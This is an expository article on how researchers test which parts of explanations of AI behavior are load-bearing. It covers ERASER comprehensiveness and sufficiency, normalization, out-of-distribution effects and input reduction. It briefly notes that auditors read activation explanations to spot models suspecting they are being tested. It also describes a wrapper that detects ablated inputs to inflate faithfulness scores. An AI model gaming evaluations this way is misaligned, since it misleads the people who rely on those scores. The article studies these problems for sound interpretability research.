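# Measuring Which Parts of an Explanation Are Load-Bearing

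## What does it mean for part of an explanation to be load-bearing?

An explanation of an AI system's behavior usually comes as text. It may be a few words selected from the document the system read, the reasoning a chatbot wrote before answering, or an English description of the numbers inside the model. Most explanations have several parts, and the behavior may depend on only some of them. A part is load-bearing if a measured result depends on it. Researchers test this by deleting the part, altering it, or keeping it and deleting everything else, and then measuring what changes.

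Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They then had a second model describe in English what the first was representing at the end of that line. The description was long and rather messy. Boiled down to three sentences, it comes to something like this:

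> This is playful, silly verse. The next line will probably end in "rabbit". The text also contains the words "Wearing my white jacket".

The last sentence is false, as the prompt shows, because no jacket appears anywhere in it. The other two are harder to judge. If the model goes on to rhyme with "rabbit", a reader may think the rabbit sentence is needed and the remark about silly verse is true but unnecessary. However, the model might arrive at "rabbit" because it has recognized silly verse, in which case the remark is needed too. Finding out requires changing something and observing the result, since rereading the description can't settle the question.

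### The model, and three kinds of explanation

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, it picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The model does this computation in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every position in the text, and the next layer computes new lists from these. Each list is called an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's plain-language account of the couplet work, describes activations as the numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out.

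A rationale is a justification for a model's output. Extractive rationales consist of words selected from the input. For example, if a program labels a film review negative, the rationale might be the two phrases in the review that support the label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) provides a standard collection of tests for extractive rationales. Free-text rationales are newly written. The best-known kind is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. An activation explanation, like the one for the couplet, is a text about what an activation represents. A model called the verbalizer writes the text, and training rewards it when another model, the reconstructor, can rebuild the activation from that text.

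An extractive rationale consists of words from the model's input. The model generates its own chain of thought and conditions on it while generating the answer. But an activation explanation is never part of the model's input, so deleting a sentence from it cannot, by itself, change the model's behavior.

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, auditors at Anthropic read activation explanations to look for things the models did not state, such as a suspicion that they were being tested. Such explanations also contain false claims, which Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. An auditor who acts on an explanation needs to know whether the sentence behind the finding was load-bearing or filler.

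### Necessity and sufficiency

A unit is whatever part of the explanation the researcher tests at one time: a word, a sentence, a reasoning step, or a claim, meaning the smallest statement that can be true or false by itself. Removing or neutralizing a unit to see what changes is an ablation. Write *R* for the measured result, say the model's confidence in its answer. For a unit *u*, two differences matter:

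- change without *u* = *R*(everything intact) − *R*(*u* altered, the rest intact)
- change with *u* alone = *R*(everything intact) − *R*(*u* intact, the rest altered)

*u* is necessary for *R* if removing only *u* changes *R*, and sufficient if removing everything except *u* leaves *R* unchanged. Both come in degrees, and "load-bearing" means necessary or sufficient, to a stated degree, for a stated result.

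*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) illustrates necessity and sufficiency with a chain of three steps. Deleting step 1 doesn't change the answer, so step 1 is not necessary. The model gives the same answer when shown only step 2, so step 2 is sufficient. A unit can be necessary, sufficient, both or neither. A unit that fails the necessity test may still matter, because another unit can carry the same information.

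Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, use a variant for written reasoning. They slightly change the numbers in a step, once with the earlier steps intact (necessity) and once with the earlier steps also changed (sufficiency), and average the sizes of the two effects. They call a step decorative if its average is very low. They ignore the sign of each effect because the model still used a mistaken step that moved it away from its answer.

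Whether sufficiency is desirable depends on how much of the explanation is being tested. DeYoung and colleagues want a rationale to be sufficient because its job is to support the output. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* treats high sufficiency in a single step as a bad sign, because if one step out of three recovers the answer, the answer probably did not depend much on the chain as a whole. I see no real conflict between these views, since DeYoung and colleagues are judging a whole rationale rather than a single step.

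Necessity and sufficiency are much older ideas than language models. In logic, *x* is sufficient for *y* if *x* implies *y*, and necessary for *y* if *y* implies *x*, so whenever *x* is necessary for *y*, *y* is sufficient for *x*. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that this does not hold for causes, since oxygen is necessary for a fire but the fire is not a sufficient cause of the oxygen. For causes, they use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's counterfactual definition of necessity. If Alice took an aspirin and has no headache, the aspirin's necessity is the probability that she would have a headache if she had not taken it. An ablation can test this kind of counterfactual directly, because we can run a model again with the part removed.

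Watson and colleagues also define a "probability of necessity" that differs from Pearl's. Theirs is the share of cases with a given outcome in which the factor is present. Suppose deleting "dreadful" from a film review changes the verdict from negative to positive. The word was necessary for the negative verdict in Pearl's sense, but across film reviews in general it would score low on Watson and colleagues' definition, because most negative reviews don't contain it.

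### Compared with what?

Whether an explanation still works after part of it is "removed or altered" can depend on what replaces that part. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake the language model Gemma-3-27B made when explaining a script that contained a function `randomNum(max, min)`. Gemma gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, but the code returns 2 to 11. The mistake almost disappears when the parameters are renamed "a" and "b", but persists when they are renamed "upper" and "lower". The name "max" is therefore necessary for the mistake under the first replacement but not the second. Together, the two results show that the mistake depends on names that suggest a range, and "max" is only one of those.

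A toy case from Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, lets one put numbers on this. A hiring program gives every man a score of 1 and every woman a score of 0, and ignores everything else, including whether the applicant is a good lifter. In the imaginary pool of applicants 90 percent are men, and all the good lifters are men. Take a man who lifts well and scores 1. How necessary is "male" for his score? The arithmetic follows from the makeup of the pool:

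| What replaces "male" | Expected score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| "Female" | 0 | 1 |
| A coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The sex of a random applicant | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The sex of a random applicant who lifts well | 1 | 0 |

The program uses only sex, yet the measured necessity of sex ranges from 1 to 0. The bottom row is calculated correctly, but it reflects a fact about the applicants, since knowing that an applicant has lifting ability is enough to infer their sex. Someone who wants to know about the program should not use that row.

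Most models need all their inputs to run, so, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes, removing a feature takes more than withholding it, and every method must adopt some convention for removal. For text, *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) lists as options a neutral filler, replacements that fit the remaining words, and replacements drawn without regard to them. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) concludes that the choice of replacements determines the character of the resulting sufficient and necessary explanations.

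People explain things to each other by comparison too. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a social science finding that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of a particular alternative. Merrick and Taly imagine grading software that gives an essay a B+. The student presumably wants to know what separates the essay from those that got an A−, and comparing it with all the essays would answer a different question.

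Some alternatives can hide what a word contributes. Watson and colleagues examined a classifier that wrongly labeled "read book forget movie" a positive review, and wanted to see which words that verdict depended on. The usual replacement for a word is a token that stands for an unknown word. Their classifier also rated that token positive, so substituting it could easily have left the verdict unchanged regardless of what the original word had contributed. They used the word "plate" instead.

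### Plausible, true, needed, faithful

People confuse four properties of a unit. It is plausible if readers find it convincing. It is true of the input if it describes the input correctly, as with the missing jacket. It is needed if removing it changes some test result. It is faithful if it agrees with what the model computes or relies on.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wrote the standard warning against confusing plausibility with faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. In their example, a judge receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning. If the explanation convinces the judge but misdescribes the program, that may be the worst possible outcome, perhaps worse than no explanation. They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who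 could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

Checking whether explanations make users better at their jobs doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

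They add that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, and that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs. Six years later, there is still no direct measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a set of proxy measures that rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by treating an explanation as a prediction about how edits to the prompt will affect the model's behavior, without making claims about its internal computation.

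*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) contains a sentence that shows how part of an explanation can have some of the four properties without the others. Suppose a verbalizer writes that an activation responds to apologetic vocabulary, such as "unfortunately" or "sorry", and that it marks a decision by the model to soften bad news. If the apologetic words are in the input, the clause about them is true, and the reconstructor may need nothing else to rebuild the activation. The clause about softening bad news is very plausible, but it may be idle, meaning that the reconstruction is just as good without it. It may also be wrong about what the activation does. If it were replaced with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction score would change only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt vector, regardless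 of whether the claim was false. Finding out whether the model is softening bad news would require altering the activation inside the model and checking whether the bad news comes out blunter.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) calls a claim grounded if replacing only that claim with a false alternative lowers the quality of the reconstruction by more than a set threshold. Grounded and ungrounded claims can each be true or false. When a claim is grounded but false, the reconstructor depends on wording that misdescribes the source. Dingeto also uses "faithful" differently from Šekrst and Geld. Dingeto applies it to claims that are true of the activation and grounded in it, and expressly excludes the model's later computation, whereas Šekrst and Geld use it for the activation's role in producing the output. Two papers could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree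 about whether an explanation is faithful.

### Three results to test against

"Needed" always means needed for something, and researchers measure three different things.

A part of an explanation can be load-bearing for the model's output. To test this, the researcher alters words in the input or steps in the chain of thought, then records the model's new answer or its new confidence in the old one. This test suits rationales because the model reads the altered text.

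A claim in an activation explanation can also be load-bearing for reconstructing the activation. To test this, the researcher deletes or changes the claim, has the reconstructor rebuild the activation from the edited text, and measures how far the result is from the original. This measurement does not involve the model under study, so Dingeto insists that the reconstruction's sensitivity to a claim is not the model's own sensitivity to it.

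The last is the model's behavior after someone changes the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the couplet explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from the original explanation and another from the edited one, scaled the difference, and added it to the model's activation at the end of the first line. Then they let the model continue writing to see which rhyme it would use.

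A claim can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, the reconstructor might need the rabbit sentence because "rabbit" accounts for a good share of the numbers in the activation, while the model's later layers don't use those numbers and get the rhyme from elsewhere in the text.

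## How are the words of a rationale tested by deleting them?

Researchers test an extractive rationale by deleting the selected words from the input, running the model again and measuring how far its confidence falls. They first used such deletions for training. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had people highlight the phrases in film reviews that justified a positive or negative verdict. They then deleted a highlighted phrase from a review to make a “contrast example”, and trained a classifier to be less confident about it than about the original. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5 to 92.2 percent.

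Researchers later used deletion to produce explanations. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) measures a word's importance by how much the prediction changes when that word is deleted and all the others stay, as Zhou and Shah (2022) summarize it in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. DeYoung and colleagues then built deletion into their benchmark, ERASER. People have marked the supporting words in its seven datasets, which include film reviews, questions about Wikipedia passages and reports of clinical trials.

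### The two ERASER scores

Let *x* be the full input, *r* the rationale, and *m* the model's confidence in the label it gave to the full input. The two scores are:

- comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)
- sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Suppose a classifier calls a review negative with confidence 0.90. Its confidence falls to 0.35 when the rationale is deleted and to 0.80 when everything except the rationale is deleted. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is the second, 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, so this rationale does well on both. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a high score means the rationale was insufficient, and several later papers reverse the sign. Comprehensiveness can also be negative, which means the model's confidence rose when the words that supposedly drove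 its prediction were deleted.

The two scores can disagree because they come from running the model on two different texts. In one of the extreme cases in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020), a Wikipedia comment contained two insults, but the annotator had marked only one. Keeping only the marked insult didn't lower the model's confidence, because that insult was enough for the verdict "personal attack". Deleting it lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001, because the other insult was still there.

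In another case, the model had to compare "A man sits on a couch" with "The man is laying down on the couch", and the annotator had marked "sits" and "laying". Deleting those two words lowered the model's confidence by 0.999, so they were necessary. Keeping only those words also lowered it, by 0.998. A person can see the contradiction from the two words alone, but this model needed the rest of the text too. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model not having learned the rule a person would use.

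### Averaging over a ranked list

Many explanation methods give every word an importance number instead of selecting a set of words, so someone has to decide where to cut the list. DeYoung and colleagues first cut it at the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. As Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, point out, that is awkward when there are no human rationales, and it makes scores from different datasets incomparable. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also average over several cutoffs. They call the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, and compute it like this:

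1. Rank the words from most to least important.
2. Delete the top 1 percent, run the model and record the fall in confidence.
3. Do the same for the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent.
4. Add up the five falls, plus a zero for the untouched text, and divide by six.

In a 200-word review, the cutoffs remove 2, 10, 20, 40 and 100 words. If the falls are 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.68, they add up to 1.50 and the averaged comprehensiveness is 0.25. To calculate averaged sufficiency, the researcher keeps the top words at each cutoff and deletes the rest. Papers use different cutoffs, and some delete one word at a time, so two figures labeled AOPC may not measure quite the same thing.

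DeYoung and colleagues used comprehensiveness to compare methods of ranking the words in film reviews. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of a text, had an average score of 0.187. Attention weights, which control how strongly the model draws on each word, scored 0.129, and a random ranking scored 0.058. Although the top words by attention weight mattered less to the classifier than LIME's, the attention ranking agreed better with the words people had marked, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 on a measure of ranking agreement.

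### Why scores from different models are hard to compare

Whether 0.25 is a good score depends on the model. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with toy models that add up the weights of four features and output 1.0 when all four are present. Model A has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Model B has weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. In models this simple the weights are the correct explanation, so we can give each model a perfect one. Deleting the features in order of weight produces these falls:

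| Features deleted | Fall in model A | Fall in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Both explanations are perfectly faithful, but B's scores higher because B relies mostly on one feature. The score also depends on how the model combines features. If either of two words is enough for the model, deleting one has no effect, but if the model needs both, deleting one has the same effect as deleting both. Edin and colleagues built two toy models that differ only in this respect, and the highest comprehensiveness any ranking can reach is 0.60 for the either-word model and 0.925 for the both-words model.

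Real classifiers differ just as much. Edin and colleagues tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa, small language models trained to sort texts into categories. On short Yelp reviews, the best possible score averaged around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared such scores across models, and they think those conclusions may need to be re-examined.

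Their remedy is to rescale each score by the range that is possible for that model and that input:

normalized score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Model A's possible scores run from 0.50 to 0.75 and model B's from 0.35 to 0.90, so both perfect explanations now get 1. But finding the exact limits means trying every order of deletion, and ten words can be deleted in more than 3.6 million orders. Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with beam search, which builds an order one word at a time and keeps only the best candidates at each step. Keeping five candidates was enough on most of their datasets, but a set of news articles required 1,000.

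Normalization changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of explanation methods within a model. On longer Yelp reviews, the correlation between sufficiency rankings before and after normalization was 0.47 for models and 0.97 for methods. Normalization is therefore necessary for claiming that one classifier is easier to explain than another, but probably not for choosing between LIME and attention weights for a single classifier.

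Carton and colleagues had proposed a correction that takes less computation, with only one extra run of the model, on an empty text. To normalize comprehensiveness, they divide the fall in confidence without the rationale by the fall with no text. To normalize sufficiency, they divide the fall with the rationale alone by the fall with no text, then subtract the result from 1 so that higher is better. Suppose the classifier from the earlier example is 0.30 confident on an empty text, a fall of 0.60. Normalized comprehensiveness is then 0.55 / 0.60, or about 0.92, and normalized sufficiency is 1 − 0.10 / 0.60, or about 0.83. If the classifier were still 0.80 confident on an empty text, normalized sufficiency would be zero, because the classifier would be no more confident with the rationale alone than with no text.

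In the Wikipedia dataset, annotators marked only insults, so a harmless comment such as "makes sense . have a good one ." has an empty rationale. The classifier's default answer is "no attack", and its confidence falls by only 0.029 when it is given no text. Without normalization, the empty rationale therefore looks almost perfectly sufficient.

Dividing by the empty-text result corrects for a model's default answer. It doesn't correct for how the model spreads its reliance over the words, which Edin and colleagues do correct for, or make scores comparable across kinds of text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, used Carton and colleagues' normalization on BERT classifiers and expected explanations to get worse on unfamiliar text, but in many cases the scores went up. For a classifier trained on Yelp, the comprehensiveness of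 a method called DeepLift rose from 0.16 on Yelp to 0.23 on film reviews. A random ranking also rose, from 0.12 to 0.19, so DeepLift's lead over chance was 0.04 both times. With a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, the random ranking scored higher (0.27) than DeepLift (0.25) and attention weights (0.22). Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend reporting a random baseline alongside every score, which takes little extra work.

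### How human rationales score

Researchers often treat the words that people mark as the gold standard for a rationale. Carton and colleagues ran the deletion tests on human rationales from six datasets: personal attacks on Wikipedia, short film reviews, long film reviews, reading comprehension, fact checking, and pairs of sentences that may contradict each other. The rationales covered from 11 percent of the words in the long reviews to 35 percent in the short ones. The four models ranged from logistic regression, a very simple classifier, to RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four.

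The human rationales did not do especially well. Deleting them lowered RoBERTa's confidence by between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the dataset, so the model often remained fairly confident in its answer without the evidence that people considered decisive. Keeping only the rationale lowered its confidence by an average of 0.23 for the sentence pairs and by 0.15 for reading comprehension. In five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for the simpler logistic regression or random forest classifiers. Some of that difference is an artifact, since weaker models tend to start with lower confidence, which leaves less room for it to fall. Normalization removed the trend.

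A model's confidence can also fall without its answers getting worse. On reading comprehension, RoBERTa was less confident when it was given only the human rationale, but it answered more questions correctly. On short film reviews, its confidence fell by nearly the same amount, and its accuracy fell too. The ERASER formulas measure only confidence, so they can't distinguish these two cases.

A human rationale might fail for at least two reasons. The annotator may have left something out, or the model may use the text differently from a person. Zaidan and colleagues, whose group produced the long film reviews, told annotators to highlight what would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, and added that they need not mark everything. The annotators were asked to justify a verdict, not to guess what a classifier would rely on. The long reviews still ranked second of the six datasets in comprehensiveness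 for RoBERTa, though one would expect such instructions to produce low scores. It seems hard to predict from the instructions alone how a set of human rationales will score.

The scores are also rather unstable. RoBERTa's sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept changing from one pass through the training data to the next, even after its accuracy had leveled off. Carton and colleagues warn that these changes, though mostly modest, could decide a close comparison between two models or two explanation methods.

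To learn more about what is inside a rationale, Carton and colleagues dropped more and more of its words at random and watched how quickly each score got worse. They read the combinations as follows:

| What the rationale is like | Sufficiency gets worse | Comprehensiveness gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with each word informative by itself | Quickly | Quickly |
| Several words repeat the same evidence | Slowly | Quickly |
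| Padded with irrelevant words | Slowly | Slowly |
| Words that work only in combination | Quickly | Slowly |

In the row on repeated evidence, dropping one of several repeated words hardly weakens the rationale, because the others remain. But the dropped word returns to the rest of the text, where it can support the verdict by itself, so losing even one word lowers comprehensiveness. The film reviews and the Wikipedia comments fit this pattern. The reading comprehension rationales, which consist of several sentences that a reader has to put together, looked more like words that support the verdict only in combination.

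### Raising the scores without better explanations

Zhou and Shah raise an awkward question about all this. If the scores measure the quality of an explanation, why bother with LIME, when a computer can search for the ranking that scores best? They took comprehensiveness minus sufficiency as the target and used beam search on short film reviews with a RoBERTa classifier:

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
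|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search was slightly faster than LIME. However, a ranking found by search might score well on the formulas and still be a bad explanation. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, left the explanations alone and changed the model. They trained a detector to tell whether a text was an original review, a rationale alone, or a review with its rationale missing, and they wrapped the classifier in a simple rule:

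- For an original review, output whatever the classifier outputs.
- For a rationale alone, output full confidence in the label.
- For a review without its rationale, output zero confidence in the label.

On original reviews, the wrapped model gave the same predictions and explanations as the unwrapped model. Its accuracy measure stayed at 92.4, but the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The comprehensiveness of randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved with the unwrapped model. Sufficiency improved much less, by 0.05 on average, because the unwrapped model was already 85.8 percent confident when given only the rationales.

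The scores are accurate for the wrapped model, which does collapse when the rationale is missing. But they don't show how it handles real reviews, which is what people want to know. The trick works because a review with words deleted is recognizably different from a real one, and this difference can also distort tests of models that don't use the trick. The trick is a risk for leaderboards where developers enter their own models, but not for comparisons of several explanation methods on one ordinary classifier.

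Hsia and colleagues also passed EVAL-X, a test designed to catch selections that reveal the classifier's prediction without being evidence for it. For example, a program could select a full stop whenever the prediction is "positive" and a comma whenever it is "negative". To guard against this, EVAL-X uses a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, to predict the correct label from the selected words. Hsia and colleagues took the classifier's prediction and selected the words in the review that were most typical of training reviews with that label. The EVAL-X model was right 83.7 percent of the time with ten such words and 92.4 percent with a hundred, compared with 92.5 percent for the classifier on full reviews. The selected words looked like good evidence, although the procedure had used nothing about the classifier except its prediction.

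Zhou and Shah defend optimizing the scores, at least when the model stays fixed. They checked their searched rankings against measures the search had not targeted. Deleting words in the searched order flipped the classifier's prediction after 25.2 percent were removed, compared with 28.1 percent in LIME's order. They also added random noise to the rankings, in case the search had exploited a few unusual fragments of text. The searched rankings lost comprehensiveness slightly faster than the others but still scored best at the highest noise level.

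As a last check, they randomized the labels of the reviews and inserted words or sentences that gave away the new label, so that a model trained on this data had to rely on the insertions. When the insertion was a single word, both the search and LIME found it every time. When only one of the two classes had an added sentence, the search placed 92 percent of the inserted words among its top-ranked words, and LIME placed 84 percent. When both classes had added sentences, LIME did better, with 72 percent to the search's 67 percent. These results are better evidence than the ERASER scores, because the search had no information about which words were inserted. They suggest that optimizing the ranking gives explanations about as good as LIME's, though the search's large lead on the ERASER scores does not carry over.

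Hsia and colleagues would not call this cheating, because they think benchmarks exist to be optimized. They consider a benchmark good only if raising its score requires real progress, as they think happened with the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. The ERASER scores fail that standard because a wrapper can raise them without improving anything. From the start, DeYoung and colleagues said their leaderboard was better viewed as a "results board" and did not claim that their measures were the best. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) later sorted the measures in 362 publications into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use.

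The models in these experiments are also old and small. BERT has 110 million parameters and picks from a short list of labels, whereas a current chatbot writes whole paragraphs, so there is no single label whose probability could fall. The formulas still work if the researcher fixes an answer, such as "yes" to a question, and lets *m* be the probability the model gives to that answer. But researchers should not expect a chatbot to produce the same numbers as BERT and RoBERTa.

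## Why can a change after deletion mislead?

Deleting words from a text removes information, but it can also leave an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the model's training data. After heavy deletion, a film review might begin "the was and of two". If a classifier trained on whole reviews becomes less confident when given this text, the deleted words may have been evidence for its verdict, or the classifier may just respond badly to gibberish. The ERASER formulas can't separate these two effects.

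In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each photograph with a constant value, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent. When they trained the same kind of network from scratch on photographs altered in this way, it reached 63.5 percent. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the photographs, and the first network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on photographs like these. Hooker and colleagues conclude that, without retraining, nobody can tell whether a drop in accuracy comes from the removed information or from the unfamiliar input.

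### Did the deletion cause the change?

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, share the worry but find this argument too weak. They point out that for one fixed model, the cause of the fall is clear. Replacing some words changed that model's prediction. A model trained on reduced texts might have reacted differently, but it would not be the model the explanation was supposed to be about.

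Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which contain information about the label. A ranking that puts the other twelve first is the worst possible, yet removing features in that order quickly lowers the accuracy of a model that is already trained. Hooker and colleagues count this as a failure of the deletion test. However, all 16 features share the same random noise, so a linear model can use the twelve uninformative ones to subtract noise from the four informative ones. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects the model's use of those twelve features, even though it is misleading about which features predict the label.

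Hase and colleagues still advise against out-of-distribution inputs, for a different reason. People expect a word's importance to reflect how the model learned to treat that word as evidence. But a model has learned nothing about kinds of input that were absent from its training, so its response to them depends largely on its random starting weights and on its designers' choices, such as the training settings. An explanation based on these responses therefore doesn't mean what people think it means. Hase and colleagues call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

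One example is a BERT model trained to label single words from a sentiment dictionary as positive or negative. To test how important a word is, the researcher replaces it with MASK, a special token that stands for a hidden word. Because each input is one word, every test compares the original word with the same lone MASK token. MASK is not in the dictionary, so the training data has no label for it.

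Suppose we train this classifier twice with different random starting weights. Both versions are 0.98 confident that "dreadful" is negative and 0.98 confident that "superb" is positive, but they happen to treat MASK differently:

| | Confidence that MASK is negative | Fall for "dreadful" | Fall for "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Second version | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.18 |

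The two versions learned the same thing about both words. Yet "dreadful" looks unimportant in the first and very important in the second, and the reverse is true of "superb". The subtraction is correct each time. The fixed-model objection also still holds, since replacing the word did cause each fall, but the size of the fall is due to chance in training.

This is an extreme case because none of the original input survives. Masking one word in a long review leaves most of the evidence in place, so I expect accidents of this kind to matter much less there. Sufficiency tests are closer to the example, since they may keep only 5 percent of the words. Hase and colleagues also found that training classifiers on reduced texts changes the scores a great deal. On a set of yes-or-no questions, rationales found by random search had a comprehensiveness of 0.56 for ordinary BERT classifiers and 0.32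 for those also trained on reduced texts. They think high scores are easier to get with unfamiliar inputs because it is easier to find a set of words whose removal pushes the confidence to an extreme.

### Five ways to remove a word

Some ways of removing a word may produce less strange inputs than others. Hase and colleagues compared five, using BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for short film reviews and for pairs of sentences that may contradict each other. They trained ten copies of each classifier from different random starts, removed a random 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens, and measured accuracy. Because every method removed the same share of tokens, they attribute differences in accuracy to how out-of-distribution each method's inputs are.

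| Method | What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The full text, with a setting that stops the model from drawing on the removed words | One of the two best |
| Special token | MASK in place of each removed word | One of the two best |
| Deletion | A shorter text with the gaps closed | Up to 4.7 points below the attention mask |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the numbers that represent each removed word | Up to 10.5 points below the special token |
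| Plausible replacements | Many texts in which another model has filled the gaps, with the predictions averaged | Often more than 10 points below the best |

Deletion shifts the remaining words to new positions, whereas the attention mask leaves them where they were. This may partly explain why the attention mask does better. Hase and colleagues recommend the attention mask or the special token for models without special preparation.

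The poor result for plausible replacements is surprising, since these are the only inputs that read like normal text. The setup may partly explain it. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues made ten random removals per text and took the majority prediction, but they made only one removal per text for replacements because averaging over them is so slow. A majority vote over ten partial views of a text should be more accurate than a single view. Replacements can also add false evidence. For example, the other model might fill the gap in "a ___ film" with "wonderful" when the original word was "dreadful".

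Even perfectly plausible replacement words can mislead, because words that fit the rest of the text can restore the evidence the researcher meant to remove, as lifting ability did in the hiring example. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that replacements chosen to fit the other features give the same results as replacements chosen without regard to them only when the features are independent, which words never are.

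### When confidence does not fall

Strange inputs can also produce the opposite error, in which a model stays confident although nothing meaningful is left. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, demonstrated this with a procedure they call input reduction:

1. Estimate how much the model's confidence would fall without each word.
2. Remove the word that matters least.
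3. Repeat for as long as the model's prediction stays the same.

Input reduction can leave a seemingly unimportant word at the end, where one would expect the important ones. In one test, a model answered questions about a paragraph by picking out a phrase from it. The paragraph said that Nikola Tesla had spent John Jacob Astor's money on his Colorado Springs experiments, and the question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction cut the question down to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. If we treat "did" as a rationale for the question, its sufficiency score is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the score of 0 that the full question would get.

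This case was not unusual. A search for the shortest remnants that kept the model's answers the same cut the questions to 2.3 words on average. People's score fell from 81 on the full questions to 32 on the remnants. When Feng and colleagues showed each remnant next to one made by removing words at random, people preferred the random one about half the time.

In another example, a paragraph named the practice grounds of two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word deleted was "Broncos". Without it, no person could tell which team the question was about, but the model's confidence about where the answer began rose from 0.90 to 0.92. It was 0.93 when the question had been cut to "Where did practice Super?"

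Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and ordinary training doesn't teach them to be unsure about nonsense. They argue that a deletion test that gives "Broncos" a low score would be accurate, because the model's answer doesn't depend on the word. I think they are right about the first deletion, which leaves a nearly normal question, but I find it harder to accept "did" as an explanation of anything. The model may have picked the phrase in the paragraph that looked most like an answer, in which case almost any other word would have worked as well.

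A word's importance can also change abruptly during the reduction. In a question about which company won free advertisement in a contest, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, after one other word was removed. A ranking computed on the full text may therefore not apply to the reduced texts used to test it.

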